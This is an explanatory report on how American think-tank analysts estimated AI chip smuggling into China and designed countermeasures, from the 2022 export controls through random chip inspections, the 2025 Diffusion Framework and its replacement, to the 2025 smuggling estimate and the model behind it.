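# CNAS, IFP and RAND analysts on AI chip smuggling and chip-level verification

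## 2022–2023: the export controls and the first smuggling estimate

AI chips are processors for training and running artificial intelligence models. They are also called GPUs (graphics processing units), and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. A company building a leading model needs thousands or tens of thousands of them. In October 2022 the United States banned sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, but some have still reached China through other countries. A small group of analysts at American think tanks has tried to estimate how many, and to design ways of stopping the smuggling. They published their first estimate in October 2023, along with a plan to inspect randomly selected exported chips.

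### What the controls forbid

The ban is an export control, a government rule that forbids selling listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses, or requires a licence first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on AI chips.

The rules of 7 October 2022 barred the export to China of chips that met both of two thresholds. The first was a computing power of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. This measure is now called total processing performance, or TPP. The second was an interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its neighbours, of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, and its successor, the H100, met both. The ban applied to them even though they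 were made in Taiwan, because it covers any chip that depends on American technology, software or equipment, according to Foreign Policy's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023).

Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of the same chips with the interconnect cut to 400 and 300 gigabytes a second. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how BIS closed this gap in October 2023. BIS dropped the interconnect test, extended the rules to chips with a TPP as low as 1,600, added a measure of computing power per unit of chip area, and applied the restrictions to 43 more countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the new rule also covered data centres that Chinese companies run outside China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, discuss Washington's later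 decision to loosen the ban by letting China buy Nvidia's H200.

### How a legal sale turns into smuggling

Diversion means moving a legally sold chip to a country or user it was not licensed for. For most of 2023, Nvidia could legally sell an A100 to a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore without a licence. A buyer who then sent the chip on to China committed a crime, but by then the exporter no longer knew where the chip was.

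American law applies to that second shipment wherever it happens, but *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) explains why it is hard to enforce. A smuggler who has no presence in the United States and lives in a country that will not extradite has little to fear from an American court. Anyone can register a shell company (a firm that exists only on paper) in days, while investigators may need years to uncover what it did. Smugglers can label the chips as gaming cards, and customs officers in these countries are not trained to tell the two apart. A server with eight H100s weighs only 123 kilograms, so by weight a single Airbus A380 could carry about 550 servers, or some 4,400 chips.

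The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had about 550 staff in 2023, roughly 240 of them in enforcement. Nine export control officers worked abroad, and the one in Singapore also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. In 2021 the bureau made about 1,000 end-use checks worldwide, covering all controlled goods. A tenth took place before a licence was granted, to vet the buyer. The rest took place after shipment, to confirm that the goods had arrived and that the end user, the organisation that finally owns or operates them, was using them as declared. BIS can fine violators, help to prosecute them, or put them on a blacklist called the Entity List. But it had no record of where exported AI chips were supposed to be.

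### The analysts and their funders

A small circle of people took up the problem. Tim Fist, an engineer by training, was in 2023 a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He has since become director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress (IFP) and remains an adjunct fellow at CNAS. Erich Grunewald, a former programmer, works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and wrote both of the CNAS smuggling papers with Fist. Janet Egan at CNAS, Tao Burga at IFP and Lennart Heim at RAND, a large policy research organisation, took part in the later work. CNAS, IAPS and RAND also share a funder, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that counts the risks of advanced AI among its causes. It supported the CNAS papers of 2023 and 2025, granted IAPS about $2.9 million and then another $828,049 in 2024, and gave RAND $2.5 million, partly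 for training in technology policy. IAPS accepts no money from for-profit organisations, and CNAS states that it keeps sole editorial control of its work. These ties don't count against the estimates, but they do mean that agreement between a CNAS paper and an IAPS paper is not independent confirmation.

### The first estimate

Grunewald and his colleague Michael Aird finished the long IAPS report on 4 October 2023. The short version for policymakers, Fist and Grunewald's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (CNAS, 2023), followed on 24 October.

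The analysts had very little evidence. Reuters reporters had found vendors in China who could supply A100s in small numbers, and a video on a Chinese site showed someone with four H100s. Fist and Grunewald guessed that hundreds of controlled chips would enter China in 2023, plausibly the low thousands. Grunewald and Aird gave a 95 percent interval of 25 to 5,000. The Foreign Policy article also mentioned reports of 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips already in China, but Grunewald and Aird, discussing the same figure, noted that most of those would have arrived lawfully before the ban.

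They guessed low mainly because Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800, which were nearly as good. They thought that with enough of these available, there would be almost no smuggling of A100s and H100s. Thirteen days after the date on their report, BIS announced a ban on the A800 and H800 too. The guess for 2023 therefore applies to a market that was about to disappear, and is little help in estimating smuggling in 2024.

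The forecast is of how many chips smugglers with links to the Chinese state could move in a year if they made a concerted effort and the United States took no new countermeasures. The CNAS paper gives a range of thousands to tens of thousands. The underlying simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, with the top of the range equal to about 4 percent of the world's AI chips in 2025. Grunewald and Aird put the median for 2025 at 5,500, with a 95 percent interval from 150 to 200,000. They estimated about a 20 percent chance of more than 25,000, a threshold they chose because OpenAI had reportedly used about that many A100s to train GPT-4.

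These numbers come from two hypothetical smuggling operations. In one, shell companies place small orders with Nvidia's distributors in ten places, including India, Taiwan, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. Grunewald and Aird started with 21 distributors and assumed that number would grow by a factor of 1.7. They gave each distributor a 60 percent chance of selling to shell companies at any given time, and assumed three such companies per distributor, each buying 100 chips a year, with 2 percent of the chips lost in transit. They reported a median of 1,500 chips. Multiplying the central values gives about 6,300, so the simulation presumably includes something missing from the written list of assumptions.

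In the other, more ambitious operation, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, which rent out computing power to real customers. Two such fronts each buy 8,000 chips a year from Nvidia or from server makers and pass 80 percent of them to China. This yields a median of 14,000 chips. The operation would add only about 3 percent to the cost of each chip, compared with 25 percent for the shell companies. The overall figure of 5,500 lies between the two results, partly because the authors have a hunch that smuggling is harder in practice than their analysis suggests.

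An interval whose top is more than a thousand times its bottom is not much of a forecast, and Fist and Grunewald did not oversell it. They asked readers to take it mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was plausible. It has also proved slippery to restate. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, describe their 2023 forecast as even odds of more than 12,500 chips in 2024, which is over twice the IAPS median for the year after that. (Their new median for what actually happened in 2024 was about 140,000.)

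The least speculative part of the argument was the case that smuggling would grow. The 2022 thresholds were fixed, while chip performance per dollar was doubling about every two years, so the gap between what China could buy legally and what everyone else could buy would widen. The number of controlled chips worldwide would also rise, creating more opportunities to divert them. As AI became more useful, Chinese companies and the Chinese state would pay more for chips. Grunewald and Aird also listed factors that might reduce smuggling, including China's economic slowdown and the option of renting chips from foreign cloud companies.

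### Inspection by lottery

The CNAS paper's main proposal is a chip registry, meant to fill the gap in BIS's records, combined with random inspections. Exporters would report every controlled chip they sold abroad, and owners would report when they resold, lost or destroyed one. Every two weeks BIS would pick chips from the registry at random and give their owners short notice to mail them to one of 30 US Commercial Service offices around the world. Staff there would check each chip's identity number, look for signs of tampering, examine the package receipts to see where the parcel came from, and send the chip back within a day or two. If an owner failed to produce a chip, BIS could open an investigation, visit the site, or block the owner from buying more.

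The scheme is cheap because it does not have to find every smuggled chip. It only has to notice when a great many have gone. Suppose S chips are abroad and N of them have been smuggled. A random draw picks a smuggled chip with probability N/S and misses with probability 1 − N/S. The chance that n draws all miss is (1 − N/S) multiplied by itself n times. To have a probability p of hitting at least one, that chance must fall to 1 − p, and solving for n gives

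n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

With 1 million chips abroad, 10,000 of them smuggled and p at 90 percent, the number of inspections needed is ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or 229. Inspecting every half-year would take about 460 inspections a year. With 10 million chips abroad and 10,000 smuggled, the number rises to ln(0.1) / ln(0.999), or 2,301 per half-year and about 4,600 a year. Fist and Grunewald round the yearly totals up to 500 and 5,000. In both cases, BIS would inspect about one chip in 2,000 each year.

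The 90 percent figure is the chance that the draws would include at least one missing chip if 10,000 were missing. It is not the chance that nobody smuggled anything if six months of draws find no missing chips. The formula also treats all 10,000 chips as missing before the first draw. If they were smuggled at an even rate over the six months, fewer would be missing during the early draws, and the chance of detecting one in that period would fall to about 68 percent. The smuggled chips would stay missing, though, so the next round of draws would probably detect one.

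Fist and Grunewald estimate the cost at about $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000. Nearly all of this is fixed: $9.9 million for 33 staff, $800,000 for a stock of replacement chips and $120,000 for equipment. Each inspection adds only about $200. That budget would buy enough capacity for 30,000 inspections a year. A pilot using BIS's existing inspectors might cost less than $1 million.

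To judge whether data centres would tolerate having chips removed from working machines, Fist and Grunewald compared inspections with ordinary breakdowns. They estimated that about 5 percent of AI chips fail each year, so a data centre already replaces about 100 of every 2,000 chips, and the scheme would remove one more. Even on Nvidia's most favourable reliability figure, 13 of the 2,000 would fail. The 5 percent is a rough extrapolation: GPUs in one older supercomputer, Titan, failed about five times as often as their specification implied, and Fist and Grunewald applied the same ratio to the A100. The added burden looks small, although the comparison slightly understates it because inspections remove working chips rather than broken ones.

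### Where the scheme could fail

The formula assumes that selecting a smuggled chip for inspection always exposes the owner. This requires that the chip is in the registry, that the owner can't send a substitute, and that the chip can't be brought back from China in time. If only a fraction of smuggled chips meet these conditions, N must be multiplied by that fraction, and the number of inspections rises.

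| Chips abroad | Smuggled | Share exposed if drawn | Inspections per half-year | Per year, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | all | 229 | 460 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | all | 2,301 | 4,600 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | half | 459 | 920 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | one tenth | 2,301 | 4,600 |
| 1 million | 100 | all | 23,025 | 46,000 |

At $200 an inspection, BIS could easily afford enough inspections to make up for smugglers evading detection half the time, or even nine times in ten. But smugglers choose their methods, so a trick that works will spread. The share of smugglers that inspections can catch could then fall close to zero, and no number of inspections would help.

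Grunewald and Aird conceded that exporters and resellers might fail to report sales to the registry or report them falsely, and that it would miss chips bought inside the United States and smuggled straight out. A duty to report new exports would not by itself cover the million or so chips already abroad. Smugglers could also declare diverted chips destroyed. If 5 percent of chips fail every year, the owners of a million chips will scrap about 50,000 annually, and false claims could be hidden among them, so BIS would have to ask for the remains. Fist and Grunewald suggested exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips, the number in one server, but shell companies could use that exemption by keeping their orders that small.

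How easily a smuggler can pass off one chip as another depends on how hard the identity number is to fake. A number printed on the casing is easy to copy onto another chip of the same model, while one built into the circuitry and read electronically is much harder to copy. The CNAS plan includes a plug-in scanner and a high-resolution camera, which ought to catch crude swaps, but it does not cover what a well-funded forger could do. By 2025 Grunewald and Fist, who wrote the plan, had lost some confidence in this approach. They wrote that smugglers can easily fool manual inspections, and proposed having chips prove their location automatically instead.

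The plan assumes the deadline will be too short for anyone to bring a chip back from China unnoticed, but it doesn't specify a number of days. The lottery selects one chip at a time, and a single chip fits in a suitcase, so it is less likely to attract attention than a cargo of 2,000. It would also pass through the same customs posts that had missed the whole cargo on its way out. This looks like the weakest of the three assumptions, at least for smugglers organised enough to track where each chip went.

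The scheme is also poorly matched to its purpose. Fist and Grunewald wrote that smuggling should ideally stay in the tens or hundreds of chips a year, yet they designed the lottery to detect 10,000. Detecting 100 missing chips in a million would take about 46,000 inspections a year, well over the planned capacity. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), a response to the October 2023 interim final rule (IFR), again urges the registry and random inspections but acknowledges the limit more openly. BIS wants to keep China from using AI for surveillance and weapons design, among other things, and some specialised models relevant to those aims need only tens or hundreds of chips. The lottery could make it hard to equip a large AI laboratory with smuggled chips, but it would do very little to stop a weapons institute from obtaining fifty.

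The CNAS paper made three other recommendations to complement the registry. BIS could require a licence or a report for large orders. It would normally approve them, but the seller would have to screen its customers, for instance by visiting their premises. Washington could encourage countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam to run their own end-user checks. Congress could give BIS about $57 million more a year, mostly to modernise enforcement, with the rest for the registry and inspections. Grunewald and Aird proposed six measures that overlap heavily with the CNAS recommendations. They thought, but gave no calculation to show, that adopting all six would cut the chance of more than 25,000 chips being smuggled in 2025 from one in five to one in twenty or less.

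## January 2025 to 2026: country tiers, compute caps and what followed them

The inspection plan would have let exporters keep selling unlimited numbers of chips to Malaysia or Singapore, with inspectors looking for missing ones afterwards. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule that went much further. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Framework, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with many exemptions, and capped how many most countries could receive. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before exporters had to comply. It is still undecided whether to control chips by country or by the company that ends up with them.

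The next day, RAND published Lennart Heim's guide to the rule, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025). It explains how the rule works and says officials wrote it to use compute, the computing power that AI chips supply, as leverage over how AI spreads around the world. Heim spoke more freely on two podcast episodes, the legal publication Lawfare's *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025) and ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*.

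### Tiers, caps and exemptions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided the world into three groups, which commentators soon called tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany. Companies based in these countries could buy chips for use there without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them on. The bottom tier was Macau, China, Russia and the other countries under an American arms embargo, and the existing restrictions on them stayed in place. All other countries, including India, Switzerland, Poland and Yemen, were in the middle tier.

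Under ordinary licences, a middle-tier country could accumulate chips with a combined TPP of 790 million by the end of 2027. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. The cap therefore comes to

790,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

India got the same cap as Iceland. A government could double its cap by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant who appeared with Heim on ChinaTalk, thought the cap was generous because the fastest supercomputer in the United States, which models nuclear weapons, has 44,000 GPUs. Chips that broke, got lost or left the country stopped counting toward the cap, which would have helped smugglers, since an owner could have made room for more chips by falsely reporting some as lost.

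Small orders were exempt from both the licence requirement and the country's cap. Each owner could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, about 1,700 H100s. The exporter had to ship directly to the owner, which would have hampered the shell companies in Grunewald and Aird's first scenario, because they bought from distributors. But the rule did not limit the number of owners. Thirty companies buying 1,700 H100s each would have imported 51,000 in a year, more than the cap allowed over three years. Each company would have had to certify that it was within its limit, which would have given BIS a paper trail, though BIS might not have had the staff to follow it.

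Companies that wanted more could apply to BIS for advance approval as validated end users, which do not need a licence for each shipment. They had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting, limit Chinese equipment in their supply chains, and regularly account for their chips. A "universal" validated end user had to be headquartered in the top tier, and one authorisation covered its data centres everywhere outside the bottom tier. A "national" one could be headquartered in the middle tier, but it needed a separate authorisation for each country. BIS set the national allowances to keep these companies about a year behind the largest clusters of chips used for training.

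| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit | In H100s, about |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per owner per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country to the end of 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, with government assurances | 1.58 billion TPP per country to the end of 2027 | 100,000 |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP per company and country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
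| Universal validated end user | 7 percent of the company's own compute | depends on the company |

The rule counted TPP rather than chips, so this example assumes that all chips are identical. An American cloud company with universal status and 1 million AI chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have placed at most 250,000 in the middle tier and at most 70,000 in any one middle-tier country, so it would have needed at least four countries to use the full allowance. To put 100,000 chips in Malaysia, it would have had to own about 1.43 million worldwide.

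Chips for validated end users did not count against the country caps, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. One company with that status could therefore have installed more computing power in Malaysia than the cap allowed for all the companies there that relied on ordinary licences combined.

### Reasons for covering whole countries

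Heim told Frazier and colleagues that there were two ways to get around controls aimed at China. Smugglers could import chips into a neighbouring country and carry them over the border, or a Chinese company could leave the chips there and use them over the internet. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was already a top cloud customer of Oracle and Google.

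The Framework dealt with smuggling more directly than with renting, which Heim said it governed "only a tiny bit". It would have affected renting mainly by steering chips towards large cloud companies that BIS had vetted and that were supposed to check their own customers.

Heim also expected the Framework to simplify licensing. Since October 2023, American companies had needed a licence for every shipment to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Saudi Arabia. Officials negotiated the conditions in private, most prominently when Microsoft wanted to build data centres with the Emirati company G42. Under the Framework, Microsoft could have obtained a single authorisation on published terms.

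Most of this explains the officials' reasoning, and Heim did not agree with all of it. Heim could not say how they had picked the middle-tier countries, called export controls a blunt instrument, and found the top tier "a bit too rigid" because the rule gave no conditions a country could meet to join it. But Heim agreed with the officials that smuggling and remote access required a proper framework of some kind, and that the United States is better off if Microsoft builds a data centre in the UAE than if a local company does.

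On the Lawfare podcast, Egan praised the government for publishing its reasoning but worried about enforcement. BIS was already short of money and now had to handle licensing for most of the world.

### Critics of the tiers and percentages

The tiers split the European Union, with Germany and France in the top tier and Poland, Austria and the Baltic states in the middle one. A German company that bought chips under the top-tier exemption would have needed American permission to pass them to a company in Warsaw, although goods otherwise move freely across that border. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) criticised this split in *Silent Saboteurs*, a paper from the research firm Rhodium Group. Officials had looked for governments with measures against diversion, and Barath Harithas suggested in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* that even dependable allies might have fallen short on enforcement.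 Neither Heim nor Egan defended Poland's exclusion. Egan conceded that the diplomatic affront mattered and expected countries to negotiate moves between tiers.

Goujon and colleagues also thought that some of the percentages and caps defied market logic and would soon be outdated. Supporters of the rule replied that the percentages matched where the world's AI chips already were, with well over half of all AI compute in the United States. SemiAnalysis data cited by CSIS support this, and put more than 75 percent of AI compute in the top tier.

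The limits were not arbitrary, but even if they suited the average company, they could still constrain a particular one. CSIS expected Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia to take it over the 7 percent limit. Because the limits matched current practice, they would mainly affect future data centres, which supporters wanted to prevent and critics thought companies should be free to build.

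CSIS calculated that the cap of 790 million TPP would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, 13,000 of its GB300s, or perhaps 6,400 of whatever chip is current in 2027. The falling chip counts exaggerate the loss, since by the rule's own measure 13,000 GB300s are as powerful as 50,000 H100s. But companies elsewhere would keep building larger clusters, so a country stuck at its cap would fall further behind them each year. The allowance for national validated end users, by contrast, would grow eightfold by 2027.

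CSIS worried more about how governments would react. Malaysia was on course to expand its data-centre capacity from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, and India was planning about 3 gigawatts. Some defenders of the rule pointed out that few middle-tier countries had ever been serious contenders in AI. CSIS answered that forbidding a country to compete is different from telling it that it was never going to win.

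### Whether China could fill the gap

Heim expected most of these countries to stay with American suppliers because China had so little to offer. Huawei's best AI chip on the market, the Ascend 910B, was about four years behind Nvidia's by Heim's estimate. Its software was also worse, and China was not producing enough chips to export on a large scale. Heim found only two models trained on Ascend chips among the roughly 260 with known hardware in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. A colleague searched worldwide for data centres using Chinese AI chips and found few.

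The database covers only existing models whose hardware is public, so it doesn't show what Huawei could deliver in 2027, which would matter more to a buyer in Malaysia. Still, CSIS reached the same short-term conclusion from production figures. SemiAnalysis projected 1.8 million of Huawei's Ascend chips by the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million AI processors in the United States alone, most of them much faster.

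They differed about the longer term. CSIS thought middle-tier countries might take a "Third Way", pooling their resources to design modest chips of their own and building on freely available Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. It compared them with China, which began a huge push for self-sufficiency after American sanctions on the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE in 2019. Egan drew the opposite lesson from critical minerals, where the United States and its partners have hardly diversified despite complaining for eight or nine years about depending on China.

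The minerals look like the better comparison, at least for the next few years. Malaysia and Brazil have neither China's budget nor its home market, and the Framework would still have let them buy American chips. But Heim told ChinaTalk that the rule would most likely fail if officials took China's weakness for granted and stopped checking. The Framework didn't last long enough to test any of these predictions.

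### Deals in place of caps

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS began to rescind the Framework. It told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. CSIS had thought it more likely than not that Trump would embrace and expand the rule. In January, Egan had more accurately predicted an approach based on deals. In May 2025 the administration announced a deal to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Framework's basic cap would have allowed the country about a tenth of that number in total over three years.

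Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a CNAS report published in July, tried to fit such deals into a strategy. The goals are close to the Framework's. The United States and its closest allies would keep the most advanced AI training, China would get no compute that gave it a meaningful military advantage, and other countries could have plenty of compute below the frontier. But Egan wanted to attract partners with investment, useful applications and tailored agreements, starting with the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, India, Australia and Britain, while enforcing the controls on China more strictly. (Open Philanthropy funded the report, and Heim and Grunewald commented on drafts.)

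Egan now warned that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains, much as CSIS had argued. In January Egan had played down the risk of rival supply chains because so few companies can make advanced chips. The new strategy is hardest to carry out in the Gulf, where Egan wanted safeguards to keep the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute. Without a general cap, officials have to negotiate that limit deal by deal. Heim had welcomed the Framework partly because it replaced this kind of private bargaining with published rules.

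Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argued that the American debate as a whole was too narrow. It concentrated on chips, models and cloud services, where the United States is strong, and this drew attention away from raw materials, 6G networks and devices, where China could win much of the market.

### Renting chips to China

In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling China the H20, a chip too weak to count towards the Framework's caps. Supporters said the sales kept China dependent on American technology, and that refusing to sell would only speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. Egan and Heim, in RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), replied that renting would bring similar benefits and leave the United States in control. A chip sold to China disappears into a data centre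 with unknown users, and the buyer may not replace it for three or four years. An American cloud company that rents out the same chip keeps it, can check who the customer is, and can cut off access at any time. The cloud company also earns rent, on top of what Nvidia earned from selling it the chip.

This is in slight tension with Heim's position in January, when he named remote use by Chinese companies as one of the two gaps to close. The positions are compatible if the company renting out the chips is American and screens its customers well. But a customer could get through the screening by lying about who owns it, just as a shell company can fool a chip distributor.

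Washington can stop a Chinese company from training more models on rented chips by cutting off its access, but the company could still use any model it had already trained and downloaded to its own machines. Heim had made a similar point to ChinaTalk about theft, saying that someone who steals a trained model no longer needs the chips that produced it.

### H200s and Chinese subsidiaries

In January 2025, the Biden administration proposed limiting sales of chips like Nvidia's H200 to Poland. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to customers in China. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same processing power, which puts its total processing performance (TPP) at more than three times the threshold in the 2022 ban.

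The decision's effect depends mainly on how many chips Nvidia sells. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that selling millions could upend the AI race, while small, slow sales would change far less and could preserve America's overall advantage in compute. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) likewise urged the government to focus less on keeping China's chips a generation behind and more on keeping America's total compute ahead. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) had argued that Chinese models would probably catch up that year, but that the United States would still own far more chips, which mattered more. A policy based on total compute would bring back the idea of a compute cap, this time for China.

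Beijing has its own reasons to limit purchases. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Beijing told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and was considering allowing H200s for advanced research. If it keeps to this policy, selling H200s will do little to keep China dependent on American technology. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute confirmed that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits, but complained that policy and enforcement had drifted.

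By mid-2026 the dispute had shifted from which countries could receive chips to who owned the companies receiving them. The Trump administration decided to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies operating outside mainland China, and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Demystifying America’s Chips War With China* defended the decision as part of a wider contest over AI. Since October 2023 BIS had already required a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, so the decision presumably tightened that rule or its enforcement.

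A rule based on who owns the buyer does not restrict Poland and Malaysia, so it avoids most of the objections that Rhodium and CSIS raised to the Framework. But BIS then has to find out who really owns each buyer, which smugglers set up shell companies to hide. A ban on sales also does not prevent a Chinese company from renting chips that someone else owns. Export controls do not cover chips sold within the United States, as Heim pointed out on the Lawfare podcast, so a Chinese-owned company could buy and use them there.

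## June 2025 to 2026: the second smuggling estimate and the criminal cases

Rules about who may own or rent a chip do little if Chinese companies can buy smuggled ones. In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist published a second estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled into China. Their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The median is about eleven times the number they had forecast for that year in 2023. Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have since brought several large cases, and in December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate that smuggling was happening.

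Grunewald and Fist also compared the smuggled chips with the others China acquired in 2024, mainly Nvidia's H20s, which were still legal to import, and Huawei's Ascends. They estimated that smuggling supplied 10 percent of the new computing power for training models, with a range from 1 to 40 percent. The median estimate for running finished models was 6 percent. These shares depend heavily on how many Ascends Huawei assembled that year. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had reportedly made enough silicon for 750,000 to 1.125 million Ascend 910Cs, but Huawei may not have assembled them all in 2024, in which case the smuggled share would be higher.

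### The evidence

Two of the paper's four arguments are about motive. Chinese traders have a long record of moving American technology past export controls. Shipments of American chips from China to Russia, for example, rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022, despite sanctions. Chinese developers also strongly prefer Nvidia, and only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. These arguments make smuggling likely but don't show how many chips are smuggled.

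Grunewald and Fist relied on journalists and online shops for quantities. The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times, The Information and the Financial Times had all found brokers selling hundreds or thousands of chips at a time. In the best-documented case, reported by The Information, a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a Malaysian shell company, with a website and email address, to hide that the buyer was Chinese. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a later estimate by the research group Epoch AI. The chips went on to China some weeks after arriving in Malaysia.

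Other merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia shipped servers to Hong Kong and then over the border to Shenzhen, sometimes labelled as tea or toys. The chips typically cost about 1.3 times the list price and arrived within weeks. If only a few chips had been smuggled, buyers would probably have had to pay much more and wait longer.

Grunewald and Fist's own contribution was a search of three Chinese sites: Baidu Tieba, JD.com and Taobao. They found 132 listings for banned chips, 57 of them for servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba gave their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards. Applying these averages to every listing gives

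57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400

which appears to be the source of the paper's figure of around 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024. The authors called the data patchy and probably unreliable, and warned that some listings might be fake or for counterfeit goods. Several sellers could also be advertising the same chips. On the other hand, the largest deals would never appear on a public forum.

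### How the model reaches 140,000

The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input thousands of times and records the spread of results. The simulation covers the same two smuggling pathways as the 2023 forecast, shell companies and cloud companies used as fronts. Unlike the forecast, it estimates smuggling through shell companies by multiplying the number of vendors in China by each one's sales. For cloud companies, it multiplies the number of fronts by the number of chips each one buys and the share it sends on.

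The middle column below shows the results if each input follows a lognormal curve, the skewed curve that Epoch AI used for the vendor count in its version of the model.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors in China | 38 | 75 | 150 |
| Chips sold per vendor per year | 204 | 1,560 | 12,000 |
| **Pathway one, total** | 7,800 | 118,000 | 1.8 million |
| Cloud companies used as fronts | 1 | 3 | 10 |
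| Chips bought by each per year | 10,000 | 32,000 | 100,000 |
| Share sent to China | 40% | 63% | 99% |
| **Pathway two, total** | 4,000 | 60,000 | 990,000 |

Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 percent chance that smugglers used only the first pathway on a large scale in 2024, a 20 percent chance that they used both, and about a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong. With those weights, the first pathway accounts for most of the estimate, and including the second raises the median from about 118,000 to about 140,000.

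The vendor count is fairly well supported. Wall Street Journal reporters had found about 70 sellers advertising online and verified 25 of them, and Grunewald and Fist assumed that the true number could be half or double. Sales per vendor are far less certain, with a high value nearly sixty times the low one. Seventy vendors would sell 14,000 chips a year if each sold 200 a year, and 840,000 if each sold 1,000 a month.

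In Grunewald and Fist's tally of the news reports, the average vendor sold about 200 chips a year, almost exactly the bottom of the range they used in their model. Seventy vendors would each have to sell 2,000 a year, ten times the reported average, to reach 140,000. Grunewald and Fist defended the higher range by pointing to single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and to professional smugglers whom reporters might never have met. They also conceded that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, which would mean the typical vendor sells less than the reports suggest. The median therefore depends mostly on their judgement about unobserved sales.

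The CNAS model draws one average sales figure and applies it to every vendor, so vendors' sales are all tiny in some runs and all enormous in others. Epoch AI thought this made the range of estimates unrealistically wide, so it let sales differ between vendors within each run. Neither approach accounts for chips that pass through two brokers, which would be counted twice.

*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (Harithas, 2024) argued for another approach, which was to base estimates on specific weaknesses in the smuggling chain. It divided that chain into buying the chips, evading customs, leaving port and passing through other countries. Grunewald and Aird had used a method closer to this in 2023, when they counted distributors and guessed how many would sell to shell companies. Counting sellers in China has the advantage of starting from chips that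 someone at least claims to have.

### Where the paper overreaches

The news reports and the listings overlap, because the Journal's seventy sellers advertised online and the CNAS search covered the same kind of market. Finding a similar number of vendors therefore does little to show how much they sold.

The wording is also firmer in some places than the model supports. Grunewald and Fist wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, but their range starts at 10,000. Using their code, Epoch AI gives the model's 90 percent interval as 17,000 to 772,000. A lognormal curve with that interval and the model's median gives about a 60 percent chance that the number exceeds 100,000. Elsewhere they write "more likely than not", which fits that probability better. They also describe the estimate as an extrapolation from known reports, meant to help officials set priorities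 until better data exist.

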